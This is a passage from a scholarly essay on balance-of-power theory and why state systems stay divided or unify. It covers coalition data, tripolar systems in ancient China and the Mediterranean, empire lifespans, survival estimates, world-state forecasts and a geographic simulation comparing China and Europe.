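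This one-third threshold is well below the one in the model of Niou and colleagues, where a state can overpower all the others once it has more than half of all resources. A leader with one third of resources is half as strong as the rest combined, so it would have to double its relative strength to get from the point where European states usually reacted to the point where, in the model, their reaction would come too late. If power shifts slowly, that gives rivals plenty of time to respond, but a leader that grew very fast could close the gap before they had agreed on terms.

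The figure of a third is less reliable than five centuries of data suggest. Most of the big coalitions formed in a few long contests, against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany, so the data contain only a handful of separate bids for dominance. Army size is also an awkward measure, because rulers enlarge their armies when a coalition forms against them. Some of France's lead in army size under Louis XIV may have been a response to the alliance against it as well as a cause.

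States balanced against the leading power much less often at sea than in Europe. Levy and Thompson examined alliances for and against the leading naval power over the same five centuries in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). As naval strength became more concentrated in one state, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading naval power were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

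Levy and Thompson explain this by what sea powers can do and what they want. A strong army can take a neighboring rival's capital, but a strong navy usually can't, and sea powers are usually more interested in access to markets than in other great powers' land. Eighteenth-century Britain could blockade France and seize its colonies, but had no prospect of governing France itself. Austrian and Prussian rulers could therefore accept British money without much fear that Britain would end up ruling them.

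If states balance against strong land powers nearby, the United States, a naval power across an ocean, is a poor test of whether states balance. The lack of a coalition against it after the Cold War is then not the puzzle it seemed to the many scholars who had expected one because America was so far ahead.

Sea powers have sometimes faced coalitions too. France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, when Britain had no major ally. The explanation that sea powers are less threatening also applies only to their relations with other great powers. Other rulers had more reason to fear them, since Britain used its command of the sea to build an empire in India.

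### Systems of three great powers

Uniting against the strongest state should be easiest in a system of three great powers, because there is little doubt about whom to ally with. Dylan Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* compares three such systems, one from the eastern Mediterranean and two from China, to test his predictions that the two weaker powers ally against the strongest and that any two prey on a third that is collapsing.

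He illustrates the first prediction with powers of 9, 6 and 3 points that divide their spoils roughly in proportion to their strength. If the weakest joins the strongest to destroy the middle one, it ends up with 5 points against 13. If it joins the middle one and they defeat the strongest, it has 6 against 12, which is better but still leaves it facing a neighbour twice its size. It should therefore prefer that all three survive.

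| System | Powers and approximate troops (the strongest at first is listed first) | Did the weaker two ally? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt (70,000–75,000), Seleucid kingdom (60,000–70,000), Macedon (40,000) | At times | Egypt collapsed, and the other two attacked it |
| China's Three Kingdoms, AD 214–264 | Wei (500,000), Wu (230,000), Shu (102,000) | Yes, after 222 | Wei conquered Shu |
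| China, 535–577 | Eastern Wei, later Qi (200,000); Liang, later Chen (100,000); Western Wei, later Zhou (50,000, rising to 170,000) | Never openly | Zhou conquered Qi |

The prediction about alliances was only moderately accurate. Macedon and the Seleucids were on good terms and fought Egypt together at least once, but Macedon often left the fighting to the Seleucids because the Mediterranean protected Macedon from Egypt and it had smaller Greek states to fight.

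In 217, Wu, then the weakest of the Three Kingdoms, nominally submitted to Wei so that it could attack Shu. It turned against Wei only in 222, after defeating Shu. Wu and Shu then stayed allies for about forty years, although each had a ruler who claimed to be emperor of all China. In the sixth century, the two weaker powers never openly allied, but they fought each other less than they fought the strongest.

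Wei is an exception to the three-state model. It had about 70 percent of China's people and, on these figures, about 60 percent of the troops. In the model, having over half should have let it destroy both rivals, yet it took half a century to eliminate one. The Yangzi protected Wu, and mountains protected Shu. Wei also had long borders to guard and repeated political crises after 226. The alliance between Wu and Shu made it risky for Wei to attack either with full force.

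Motin's prediction about a collapsing power has much better support. When Egypt collapsed, Macedon and the Seleucids both attacked it, though Egypt had asked each of them for help. When civil war broke out in Liang in 548, both northern powers took land from it. As Shu was falling in 263, its ally Wu sent troops to seize eastern Shu before Wei could. Chen took what it could from Qi in 577 but soon lost it.

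None of these states had to want an empire to act this way. If one neighbour is going to take the failing state's land, the other falls behind by staying out. Fear of falling behind can lead a state either to balance against a rival or to prey on a weak neighbour, and it may have to choose very quickly.

Domestic trouble mattered more than size in deciding who won. Of the three states that led at the start, only Wei ended its system by conquest. Rebellion ruined Egypt, and poor leadership in Qi let Zhou, at first the weakest power, catch up through reform and then destroy Qi.

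Once a three-power system broke down, one power soon dominated. Wei's successor Jin conquered Wu 16 years after Shu fell, and Sui reunified China 12 years after Qi fell. Eckstein dates Rome's position as the only great power in the Mediterranean to 188 BC, 14 years after the attack on Egypt, although Rome was not one of the original three powers.

Three cases are too few to make this a rule. Motin also left out several other tripolar systems because they had lasted only a few years, too short a time to learn much from. The three he kept lasted 79, 50 and 42 years, so they overstate how long such systems usually last.

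### What counts as balancing

The historian Paul Schroeder made a more troublesome objection, because his evidence came from modern Europe itself. In a 1994 article covering about 300 years of European diplomacy, he argued that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some stayed neutral or withdrew, some joined the stronger side, and some appealed to law or a shared institution. During a crisis in the German empire in 1785, for example, small states that couldn't stop Prussia or Austria by force turned to international law and tried to form their own union.

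Schroeder's examples include some of the most famous coalitions. The Dutch negotiated with France for part of the Spanish Netherlands instead of simply opposing it. Austria was often more interested in taking land from the Ottomans. England's William III, usually remembered as Louis XIV's great opponent, agreed with him to divide the Spanish inheritance. In Schroeder's view, England then entered the War of the Spanish Succession for colonies and trade, not to balance against France.

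The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied to Schroeder in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). They accept that he showed that states, taken together, don't generally balance, and that this contradicts one of Waltz's predictions. But they deny that it refutes neorealism, the wider family of theories that explain states' behavior by anarchy and the distribution of power. They argue that the states in his examples were still responding to outside dangers and opportunities in ways that suited their strength. Gilpin, whom they count as a neorealist, would not have expected much balancing.

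This defence saves the wider approach but makes it hard to test. If balancing, hiding and joining the strongest all count as sensible reactions to danger, then almost anything a state does will fit the approach. It needs to predict which reaction a given state will choose. The two predictions about neighbours and strong states are attempts to do this, but the Syrian kingdoms that paid tribute while Damascus fought are hard to reconcile with the one about neighbours.

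Schroeder's findings can be right alongside Levy and Thompson's because they studied different sets of states. Schroeder included many small states, most of which couldn't have changed the outcome, while Levy and Thompson focused on the great powers. A coalition of three or four great powers may be enough to stop a state that seeks dominance, even if twenty smaller states hide or join that state.

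Scholars also differ over motives. Any count of alliances against the leading land power would include England's war against Louis XIV. Kaufman and colleagues' rule would count it only if England aimed to stop a French hegemony, and Schroeder thinks it didn't. For a study of whether systems stay divided, the alliance's effect matters more than its motive, because an ally's soldiers are equally useful whether it joined for gain or out of fear. The motive matters for predicting the next war, when the potential hegemon might win over an ally that had joined for gain by offering it more.

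In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Daniel Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that their evidence counts strongly against balance as the normal condition of international politics. He separates balance-of-power theory from theories of balancing, which explain why states resist, and from theories of power balances, which explain why strength is sometimes evenly spread. A balance can arise without any state seeking it, for example if distance stops every conqueror.

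Nexon thinks only a weak form of balance-of-power theory might survive. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he describes a form that keeps the pressures Waltz identified but separates them from Waltz's predictions about how whole systems end up. Anarchy still gives states a reason to worry about a rising power, but whether they stop it depends on factors Waltz left out. The weak form is easier to defend, but it can't by itself predict how long a divided system will last.

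## Counts of how long divided and unified systems have lasted

Wilkinson classified the arrangement of power in East Asia at 25-year intervals. His classification shows how common each arrangement was over the long run because it includes quiet periods, whereas case studies concentrate on the years when one state became dangerous. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* (2004), he classified the ancient Near East at ten-year intervals. He counts a lone great power as a hegemon only if other states, especially former great powers, submit to it or pay it tribute.

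| Arrangement | East Asia, 1025 BC–AD 1850 (116 readings) | Near East, 1500–700 BC (81 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal empire | 12 (10%) | 0 |
| Hegemony | 11 (9%) | 3 (4%) |
| One great power, no hegemony | 34 (29%) | 21 (26%) |
| Two great powers | 14 (12%) | 6 (7%) |
| Three great powers | 11 (9%) | 15 (19%) |
| More than three | 32 (28%) | 36 (44%) |
| Many small states, no great power | 2 (2%) | 0 |

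No arrangement accounts for a majority of the readings in either region. Wilkinson concludes that East Asian history does not support the idea that a multipolar system, hegemony or universal empire is the normal condition. He finds several different "stability epochs" instead. The first eight readings, from 1025 to 850 BC, all show hegemony under the Zhou. None of the 18 readings from 725 to 300 BC has a single leading power. From AD 1025 to 1225 there were always more than three great powers, and after 1375 there was usually only one, first the Ming and then the Manchu dynasty.

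The number of great powers often changed within these epochs. In East Asia, the arrangement differed between consecutive readings in 60 of 115 cases.

Universal empire looks much rarer in Wilkinson's count than in Scheidel's figures, where the land once held by Qin was under one government 42 percent of the time. This is mainly because Wilkinson's system covers a larger area, which eventually included Korea, Vietnam, Tibet, Mongolia and much of South-East Asia. The Ming ruled China but not the Mongols, so he usually classes them as a lone great power rather than a universal empire. In his count, universal empire never lasted more than three readings in a row.

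Because the readings are 25 years apart, the series also misses Qin's empire, which rose and fell between the readings for 225 and 200 BC. Some of the classifications are debatable too. Wilkinson infers a universal empire in 1800 partly from the "deferential behavior" of Burma, Siam and North Vietnam, which all had their own rulers. Watson would probably have called that hegemony, or less. With only twelve readings of universal empire in nearly three thousand years, a few decisions like this one noticeably change the count.

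### What follows a single great power

In the East Asian readings, the system became unipolar, with a single great power, 18 separate times. Ten of these periods led to hegemony or universal empire, in which that power dominated the rest, and eight ended with power more divided. Four of the ten belong to the Han dynasty, whose control over its neighbours came and went.

East Asia very rarely moved directly from division to domination. Of the 59 readings with several great powers or none, only one, for AD 725, came just before a reading of universal empire, and none came just before hegemony. (A short unipolar period may have fallen between two readings.) The risk of domination over the next 25 years was about 2 percent when there were several great powers or none, and about 29 percent when there was only one.

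In the Near East, by contrast, seven unipolar periods ended between 1440 and 720 BC, and each gave way to a system with two or more great powers. This happened because the leading power turned inward or fell into civil war. Egypt gave up foreign commitments under Akhenaten to concentrate on reform at home, and Assyria lost its lead to civil war in the 1050s and again in the 820s BC. Wilkinson also looked for the coalitions against the leader that balancing theory predicts, and found that they often formed late, if at all, and always failed.

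The coalition led by Damascus stopped the Assyrian army several times, so "always failed" is harsh, but it didn't end Assyria's position as the only great power, which is what Wilkinson was measuring. He also suggests that a historian of a later empire might blame the Near East's lasting division on the leaders' methods of rule, which relied on personal loyalty and tribute where Rome or China would have used officials. On that view, the division lasted mostly because nobody yet knew how to end it. Assyria improved its methods in the eighth century BC and ruled nearly the whole region by the seventh, after Wilkinson's series ends.

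In *After Polarity*, Kopalyan (2014) also asks what follows unipolarity, with the future of American power in mind. He is especially interested in whether a world with one great power can become a world with none. In Wilkinson's East Asian series, this happened twice, around 750 BC and AD 900. Kopalyan also finds that unipolarity was the most common arrangement in both East Asia and India.

Wilkinson classed the world of 2004 as unipolar without hegemony. Ten of 18 such periods led to domination in one of the two regions, and none of seven did in the other. If his classification still holds, a forecast would therefore depend heavily on which region it was based on. Averaging the two would mean little without some way to tell which region the present world resembles.

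The Indian record bears on whether an arrangement becomes more or less secure as it ages. Wilkinson and Tsirel (2006), in *Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations in the 'Longue Duree'*, applied several statistical tests to India between 500 BC and AD 1800. Some arrangements proved more stable than others, and the changes fit a Markov process better than a Poisson process. In a Markov process, the chance of each possible next step depends on the present arrangement but not on the path that led to it. In a Poisson process, which the changes resemble at first sight according to the journal version of the paper, events come at random at a steady average rate, and the age of an arrangement has no effect on its chance of ending. Nearly all change in India went through periods with one or two great powers, under rules that held for more than 2,000 years. The study also detects cycles of 300 to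 400 years, but these are hard to establish from 2,300 years of data, which could contain only six or seven repetitions.

### How long empires last

A unified system can break up again, so the lifetimes of empires matter too. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted roughly 220 years on average. The distribution of their lifetimes was close to exponential, so an empire 300 years old was no more likely to fall in the following year than one that had lasted 30. Many of these empires ruled only part of their system.

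Wilkinson's *Cores, Peripheries, and Civilizations* gives dates for 20 universal empires in different parts of the world. They range from Assyria's 11 years of complete dominance (663 to 652 BC) to the 670 years of Egypt's Old Kingdom. The average is about 233 years, close to Arbesman's figure. The median is about 153 years, close to the 161 years expected from an exponential distribution with the same average.

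This agreement deserves less weight because the dates depend on a generous definition of universal empire. The list treats the Mongols, Ming and Manchus as one universal empire lasting 571 years, from 1279 to 1850. In Wilkinson's later and more detailed series, 16 of the 23 readings from 1300 to 1850 show only one or two great powers, with no hegemony or empire. Using the later series would replace the one long empire with several short ones.

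The political scientist Rein Taagepera used historical atlases to measure how the area of empires changed over time, so he did not have to choose a single date for each empire's end. *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) summarises his work, including a recent study with Miroslav Nemčok. Empires that grew quickly usually did not stay large for long. The western Roman Empire grew roughly along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. After its peak, it shrank gradually for four centuries and then collapsed.

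If empires that grow fast usually fall early, the chance of collapse depends on how an empire was built, and a single average for all empires hides this. Qin, for example, conquered its last six rivals in about ten years, from 230 to 221 BC, and fell about 15 years later. Chase-Dunn and Zhai also cite the anthropologist Thomas Barfield, who compared thirty empires of Europe, Asia and Africa. He found that conquerors from outside the richest regions could build larger and longer-lasting empires if they learned to live off their own subjects' production, because they understood both the rich regions and the lands outside them.

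### A survival estimate

A rough estimate of how long a divided system might last requires only the number of unifications and the number of years in which one could have happened. The Chinese system Hui studies lasted 435 years, from 656 BC until Qin unified it in 221 BC. The European system she studies began in 1495 and, if the present global system is its continuation, has gone 531 years without unification as of 2026. Its final length is unknown, but those 531 years still count in the estimate.

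Together that makes one unification in 966 years, which gives a hazard rate (the chance per year that a system still divided becomes unified) of about 0.10 percent. If this rate, *h*, stays constant, the chance that a system remains divided for *t* years is e^(−*ht*), or about 90 percent for a century and 36 percent for a millennium.

One event is very little evidence, so the record is compatible with a wide range of rates. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.58 percent a year. At the higher rate, 966 years would bring between five and six unifications on average, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be only 2.5 percent. At the lower rate, the chance of seeing even one would be 2.5 percent. Across this interval, the chance that division lasts a millennium ranges from 97 percent down to 0.3 percent. For a century it ranges from 99.7 down to 56 percent,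 so even at the higher rate, division is slightly more likely than not to last the next hundred years.

The choice of cases is a more serious difficulty than the arithmetic. Hui compared these two systems because their outcomes were different. Anyone who picks one system that ended in empire and one that didn't will always find exactly one unification, whatever the true rate is. Only the lengths of the two systems carry information, and those depend partly on where she started counting. Changing the cases or the dates gives quite different results:

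| Evidence | Unifications | Years of division | Chance per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui's two systems, with Europe continued to 2026 | 1 | 966 | 0.10% | 36% |
| The same, but with Europe starting in AD 476 | 1 | 1,985 | 0.05% | 60% |
| Hui's two systems and the Mediterranean before Rome unified it, 316–20 BC | 2 | 1,262 | 0.16% | 20% |
| The 15 state systems that Wilkinson dates | 13 | about 7,300 | 0.18% | 17% |

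The last row is the best of these, because nobody chose the systems to make a point about balancing. Wilkinson started from a list of 14 civilisations, by which he means networks of cities and states that fought and allied with each other but not with outsiders. He then recorded when each was divided and when it was under one ruler. Of the 15 periods of division he gives lengths for, 13 ended in a universal empire. India's lasted 1,231 years before a larger system absorbed it, and the remaining one has continued since AD 235. His table gives 174 years for the Chinese division of AD 184 to 589, but those dates are 405 years apart, and the total above uses the longer figure.

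With thirteen events, the statistical interval is much narrower. The chance of lasting a millennium is between about 5 and 39 percent, and the best estimate for a century is 84 percent. But the calculation treats the cases as independent, and they aren't. Three are periods of division in China, where each new dynasty could copy its predecessors' methods. The total also leaves out the periods before the first known empire in many regions, because nobody knows when they began.

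The system that now covers the world has been divided since AD 235, or for 1,791 years. In Wilkinson's view, it began around 1500 BC, when the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks joined, and it later absorbed all the other systems that still existed. He regards Rome as its last universal empire, although Rome never conquered Persia.

The present system has lasted 1,791 years, which could easily be luck rather than unusual robustness. The other 14 systems ended at a rate of about 0.24 percent a year. At that rate, a given system would have only a 1.5 percent chance of lasting 1,791 years, but the present system is the longest survivor of fifteen, and the chance that at least one of fifteen would last that long is about 20 percent. Its size may also have helped, since the system grew over time and a would-be conqueror had more and more to conquer.

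### Why the rate need not stay the same

A constant hazard rate is a convenient assumption with little evidence behind it. Even if the rate never changes within any one system, the average rate can fall over time among the systems that survive. Suppose that half of all systems are fragile, with a 0.5 percent chance of unification each year, and half are robust, with a 0.05 percent chance. The average at the start is about 0.28 percent. After 500 years, only 8 percent of the fragile systems are still divided, compared with 78 percent of the robust ones. Nine in ten survivors are then robust, and the average rate across all survivors has fallen to 0.09 percent, so an old system is less likely to unify in a given year than a new one.

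The East Asian readings suggest that the rate also changes within a system. If the danger over 25 years is about 2 percent when several powers compete and 29 percent when one stands alone, a long-run average will be too high for most periods and far too low for a few. An estimate for the present should start from how power is distributed now and how fast that is changing, and use the average only as a rough check.

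The technology of conquest has also changed. Most of the 7,300 years date from when armies walked, and distance protected states in ways it no longer does. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, make conquest harder, and advanced AI could raise or lower the rate again. The statistical interval doesn't account for these changes, because it covers only the error from having few events and assumes that the future comes from the same distribution as the past.

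A system can be divided most of the time and still unify occasionally. Wilkinson's list has about 560 years of division for every unification, and a universal empire lasts about 233 years on average. If systems alternated at those rates, they would be divided about 70 percent of the time in the long run. That is reassuring for anyone who cares whether the world is divided in a particular century. It is much less reassuring if the next universal empire could prevent all later rivals from emerging, because then only the first unification would matter.

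### Forecasts of a world state

Several scholars think the long-run trend points towards a single world state. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro based his forecast on the falling number of independent political units. He estimated that there were about 600,000 in 1000 BC, most no bigger than a village. Projecting the decline forward, he expected only one to be left by about AD 2300. In a 2004 article, he expected this to happen by force, because he thought states do not give up their independence willingly.

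His date depends on the decline speeding up a great deal. The number of units fell from 600,000 to about 200 by AD 2000, halving roughly every 260 years. At that pace, the world would reach a single state around AD 4000. To get there by 2300, the number would have to halve about every 39 years.

For most of the last century, the number of states has risen. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. Chase-Dunn and Zhai describe two waves of decolonisation, the first beginning with the American colonies in 1776, that left a world made up mainly of formally sovereign states. Carneiro could reply that most of the new states are small and that the number of great powers matters more, but there are too few great powers to fit a reliable curve to their number, which has risen and fallen many times.

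The original figure for 1000 BC is also a guess. There were obviously far more independent communities then, so an error in the figure would hardly affect the direction of the trend, but it would affect the date. Much of the fall came from states absorbing villages and chiefdoms that had no officials or standing army, which is a very different task from conquering the last few great powers.

Taagepera's extrapolation, based on the sizes of large states, puts a single world state in the fourth millennium, more than seven centuries after Carneiro's date. The two methods agree on the trend but differ by many centuries on when it ends, so the dates mainly reflect the choice of measure and curve. Peter Peregrine, Melvin Ember and Carol Ember (2004) used archaeological evidence to project the growth of political units from prehistory into the future. They called their article an exercise in "archaeomancy",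 or divination by archaeology, which is a fair warning that such dates are speculative.

These forecasts also assume that growth in the size of states will eventually produce unity. States have grown partly because the systems around them have grown, and a larger empire in a larger system may be no closer to ruling all of it. Wilkinson found no steady movement towards central control in the Near East between 1500 and 700 BC, although unipolar periods became slightly more common in the second half. The Indian study found no progression in either direction over 2,300 years. Chase-Dunn and Zhai point out that the leading economic role in the modern system passed from a Genoese and Portuguese partnership to the Dutch, then the British, then the Americans, while several sovereign states went on competing at the system's centre.

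*Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), by the political scientist Alexander Wendt, relies on an argument about causes, so it doesn't need a curve. Wendt takes the idea of a struggle for recognition from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to accept them as equals, and those who are denied this will eventually fight for it. As weapons improve, the fighting becomes more destructive, which gives states a reason to settle their conflicts through common institutions.

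Wendt describes stages in which states first accept each other's sovereignty, then stop using war to settle disputes, and then agree to defend each other against any attacker. Each arrangement remains fragile because a state can still withdraw its recognition or protection. The process can end only when a common authority has a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Wendt guessed that this would take one or two centuries.

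His world state could exist without a single government in charge of everything, and nations could keep their own cultures, politics and even armies, as long as common institutions controlled the use of force. He doesn't expect a world empire to be the final result, because its subjects would still lack recognition as equals and would go on resisting. Carneiro also expects a world state, but predicts almost the opposite on this point.

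Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for leaders to choose differently. Fear of destructive weapons might equally lead states to keep their distance and deter each other without a common authority. The desire for recognition can also increase the number of independent powers, because groups denied it may break away, as colonies did from their empires. Wendt answers that such arrangements are temporary. That is hard to test without a deadline, and Waltz's prediction of an eventual return to balance has much the same problem.

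Wendt's argument matters for the survival estimate because it describes a way for division to end that the historical count does not measure. The thirteen universal empires in Wilkinson's list arose mainly by conquest, so they are almost no guide to how likely independent great powers are to create a common authority by agreement. A union in which no single state controlled the others would also be neither a hegemony nor a universal empire.

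## Simulations of geography and the growth of states

Europe has been divided for roughly three times as long as China was before Qin unified it. In the best-known geographical explanation, *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that high mountains, dense forests and a deeply indented coast split Europe into separate regions, while China had few such barriers. China also had no large island close enough to threaten the mainland. Two long navigable rivers, the Yellow River and the Yangzi, connected its heartland from east to west, and the land between them was fairly easy to cross.

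In 2015 the economic historian Philip Hoffman objected to Diamond's argument on the grounds that China is much more mountainous than Europe. Mountains cover more than 37 percent of modern China and little more than 10 percent of Europe. The difference remains large without Tibet and the far west. In China's traditional farming region, a third of the land is above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent in Europe.

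*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer model to test whether Diamond could be right in spite of this. (Koyama also reviewed Scheidel's book.) Scheidel had to reason through each alternative history separately, but a simulation can run history many times under rules that anyone can inspect.

### States on a map of hexagons

The model divides the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. In the model, China is the 1,415 cells south of the Great Wall, and Europe is the 1,285 cells west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. Each cell has a ruggedness, based on how much its elevation varies, and a measure of extreme heat or cold. It also has a productivity, based on the calories that its best available cereal could yield. At first only cells with alluvial soil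 are productive, because early farmers did best there, and the other cells catch up over time.

The simulation starts in 1000 BC with every cell independent and runs to AD 1500 in steps of five years. At each step, a cell may come into conflict with one of its neighbours, with a probability proportional to the cell's productivity, because rich land is more tempting to attack. Richer neighbours are also more likely to be the opponent. If the two cells belong to different states, those states go to war; otherwise nothing changes.

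Call the two states' total productivities Y₁ and Y₂, and let *d* measure the difficulty of terrain and climate in the harsher of the two disputed cells. The first state wins with probability

Y₁ / (Y₁ + Y₂) × 1 / (1 + *d*)

On flat land with a mild climate, *d* is zero, so a state with 60 units beats a state with 30 in two wars out of three. In rough country where *d* is 2, the stronger state wins 22 percent of wars and the weaker one wins 11 percent. The other 67 percent end with no change.

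The winner takes only the disputed cell, but its total productivity rises, which improves its odds on all its other borders, so each conquest makes the next more likely. But a state fighting several neighbours at once has to divide its strength among them, and its border cells can secede. The chance that a border cell secedes is proportional to *d* and to the state's number of border cells, so a state with a long frontier through rough country loses land fastest.

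Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues took some of their settings from military statistics and chose others themselves:

| Feature | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (*d*) from terrain alone | 2 for a cell more rugged than 90 percent of the others | Statistics by the military writer Trevor Dupuy, in which defence in bad terrain is about twice as strong as attack |
| Wars across the sea | A tenth as likely as on land, and only within about 330 km | The share of sea battles among historical battles on Wikipedia |
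| Strength a state can bring from across the sea | One third | Dupuy's statistics |
| Secession | A very low rate | Chosen so that secession would not be the main cause of Europe's division |

Even at that low rate, a state covering all of Europe would lose about 90 cells, twice the area of Austria, every 250 years. A state covering China would lose about 22, because its frontier is more compact.

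In the basic version, an army's strength doesn't fall with distance on land, contrary to Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient. An army from the Yellow River fights as well in the far south as at home. In two other versions, which penalize moving resources to the battlefield, China still unified much sooner than Europe.

### Where the mountains are

The study measures unity with the Herfindahl index, which economists normally use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the states' shares of the region's cells. A region under one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five scores 0.2. If one state has 60 percent of the cells and four others have 10 percent each, the score is 0.4.

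Over 30 runs, China's average score passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, which corresponds to AD 500, and was close to 1 by the end. Europe's was still about 0.2 in AD 1500. The researchers then removed the obstacles to conquest, the differences in farmland, or both.

| Version | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Close to full unity by AD 1500 | Still divided |
| No obstacles from heat or cold | Unifies sooner than Europe | Somewhat more united by the end than in the basic model |
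| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | Unifies first | Unifies a few centuries later, under an empire from eastern Europe |
| Equal farmland everywhere | Almost the same as in the basic model | Almost the same as in the basic model |
| No obstacles and equal farmland | Unifies at about the same pace as Europe | Unifies at about the same pace as China |

The fourth version answers Hoffman's objection. With equal farmland, obstacles are the main remaining difference between the two regions, and China still unifies first even though it has more mountains. Most of China's mountains are in the south and west, around the edges of a large northern plain. A state that controls this plain can overpower the more rugged regions, which are harder to unite and so seldom produce a rival of the same size. Europe has fewer mountains, but the Alps and the Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France,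 and the sea separates Britain and Scandinavia from the rest. Several states of similar size can therefore grow behind these barriers. The flat country from France to Poland is also open to invasion from several directions.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that either terrain or the location of good farmland is enough to explain both Chinese unity and European division. Their evidence for terrain is stronger. When they remove the terrain obstacles from the simulation and keep the differences in farmland, Europe also unifies, but a few centuries later than China, so farmland alone doesn't explain why Europe has stayed divided since Rome.

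That experiment removes secession as well as terrain, because secession depends on *d* and no cell can secede when *d* is zero everywhere. States can then gain land from each other but never break up from within, so given enough time one of them must end up with everything. Lasting division in the model needs some way for large states to lose land other than to a stronger neighbour, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing secession from the direct effect of mountains on war.

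### Checks against the historical record

The simulated China unifies later than the real one. Qin completed its conquest in 221 BC, but in the run the study illustrates, a single state controls northern China around AD 500 and still doesn't fully control the south. The researchers reply that much of the south was outside Chinese control under Qin, and that Yunnan, in the south-west, came under Chinese rule only in 1276. This is a reasonable defence of the overall trend, but the real China was divided in AD 500, so the simulation's resemblance to it at that date is partly accidental.

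Wars in the model also move borders slowly. A state can advance one cell, about 55 kilometres, in five years, whereas Qin annexed six kingdoms in about ten years.

In the basic model, every unification of China starts from one of three neighbouring plains along the lower Yellow River and the Yangzi. Qin, which unified China, was based farther west, in the Guanzhong plain. Guanzhong becomes a starting point only when the model gives extra weight to the nearby steppe and to loess, a soft soil that is easy to farm with simple tools. The basic model therefore explains China's unification better than it explains Qin's role in it.

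Rome is the obvious exception to European division. In the simulation, neither raising the productivity of land around the Mediterranean nor giving Rome a military advantage produced a Roman Empire on its own. The two together produced larger Mediterranean empires, but these didn't regularly expand beyond the Alps. This fits Scheidel's view that Rome depended on unusual conditions.

In another experiment, the simulation began with the map of AD 250, when Rome still ruled much of Europe and China had split into three. The researchers added random crises that could break up any state. The Roman Empire never returned after a collapse, while China consolidated again every time. The researchers then started Europe with an empire the size of Charlemagne's and China divided into seven, and China still finished more united. These results suggest that the regions' starting points mattered much less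 than their geography.

In the model, chance and productivity determine which neighbour a state fights, and states never plan campaigns or ally against the strongest state. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues left strategy out because it would have made the simulations too large to run, but they expect that including it would strengthen their results. Europe had several states of similar size, so there were plenty of partners for a coalition. In China, they argue, one state grew so large so early that joining it made more sense than resisting, and a coalition against it was probably never workable.

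The Chinese record doesn't support that last claim. According to Hui, an alliance defeated Qin as late as 247 BC. Geography may have made Chinese coalitions harder to sustain, but a model without coalitions can't show this. It does show that Europe could have stayed divided even if no state had ever deliberately balanced against another.

### Threats from the steppe

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that the direction of outside threats decided whether one large state or several smaller ones could afford to defend a region. China's serious invaders nearly all came from the north, where it bordered the Eurasian steppe for thousands of kilometres. The nomads of this grassland, which runs from Hungary to Manchuria, fought on horseback, had no cities to capture and could retreat almost indefinitely. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south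 and Magyars from the east.

The mathematical model treats a region as a line, with threats arriving at one end or both. Each state has one capital. Its army weakens with the square of the distance from the capital, and the army's cost rises with the square of its strength.

Suppose that the whole region yields 320 units of tax, that an army costs the square of its strength, and that it loses 40*t*² units of strength at a distance *t*, measured as a fraction of the region's length. A moderate threat at both ends requires a strength of 10 at each frontier. An empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 20, since the army loses 10 on the way to either end. This army costs 400, but the empire has only 320. If there are instead two states, with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end, each needs an army of only 12.5. That costs about 156, which each state can pay from its 160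 units of tax.

Suppose the only threat comes from the north, but stopping it takes a strength of 13. A capital a quarter of the way in needs an army of 15.5, which costs about 240. An empire can pay for this with taxes from the whole region. If the region is divided into two states, the northern one has only 160 and can't pay for the army, while the southern one is safe behind it and contributes nothing.

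The location of China's capitals fits this account. China was under unified rule for 1,418 years between 221 BC and 1911. The capital was at Chang'an or Beijing for 1,187 of those years, even though both cities were near the northern frontier and away from the main centres of population. The later Roman emperors also moved towards their frontiers, and several ruled from different cities.

Ko and colleagues also tested the argument on 203 decades of Chinese history. Each additional nomadic attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance that China was unified in the same decade, but a roughly 2 point higher chance in the next. In the long run, each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 point higher chance of unification. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade on average, so the total association is large.

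The estimate depends on the controls. With controls for weather and for periods of nomadic rule in northern China, the coefficients of the study's simpler model imply a long-run rise of about 3.7 points per attack. The periods of nomadic rule matter because the Mongols and the Manchus unified China by conquering it. A nomadic conquest would produce the same correlation as a defensive union, but for a different reason. The data start in 220 BC, one year after Qin's victory, so they can't show whether the steppe contributed to the first unification.

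The explanation fits Europe best before about 1100. The Viking and Arab threats then receded, yet the number of European states rose from 61 in 900 to 114 in 1300. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explain the increase. They suggest that the earlier division gave independent cities and the papacy time to establish themselves, and that both then kept Europe divided.

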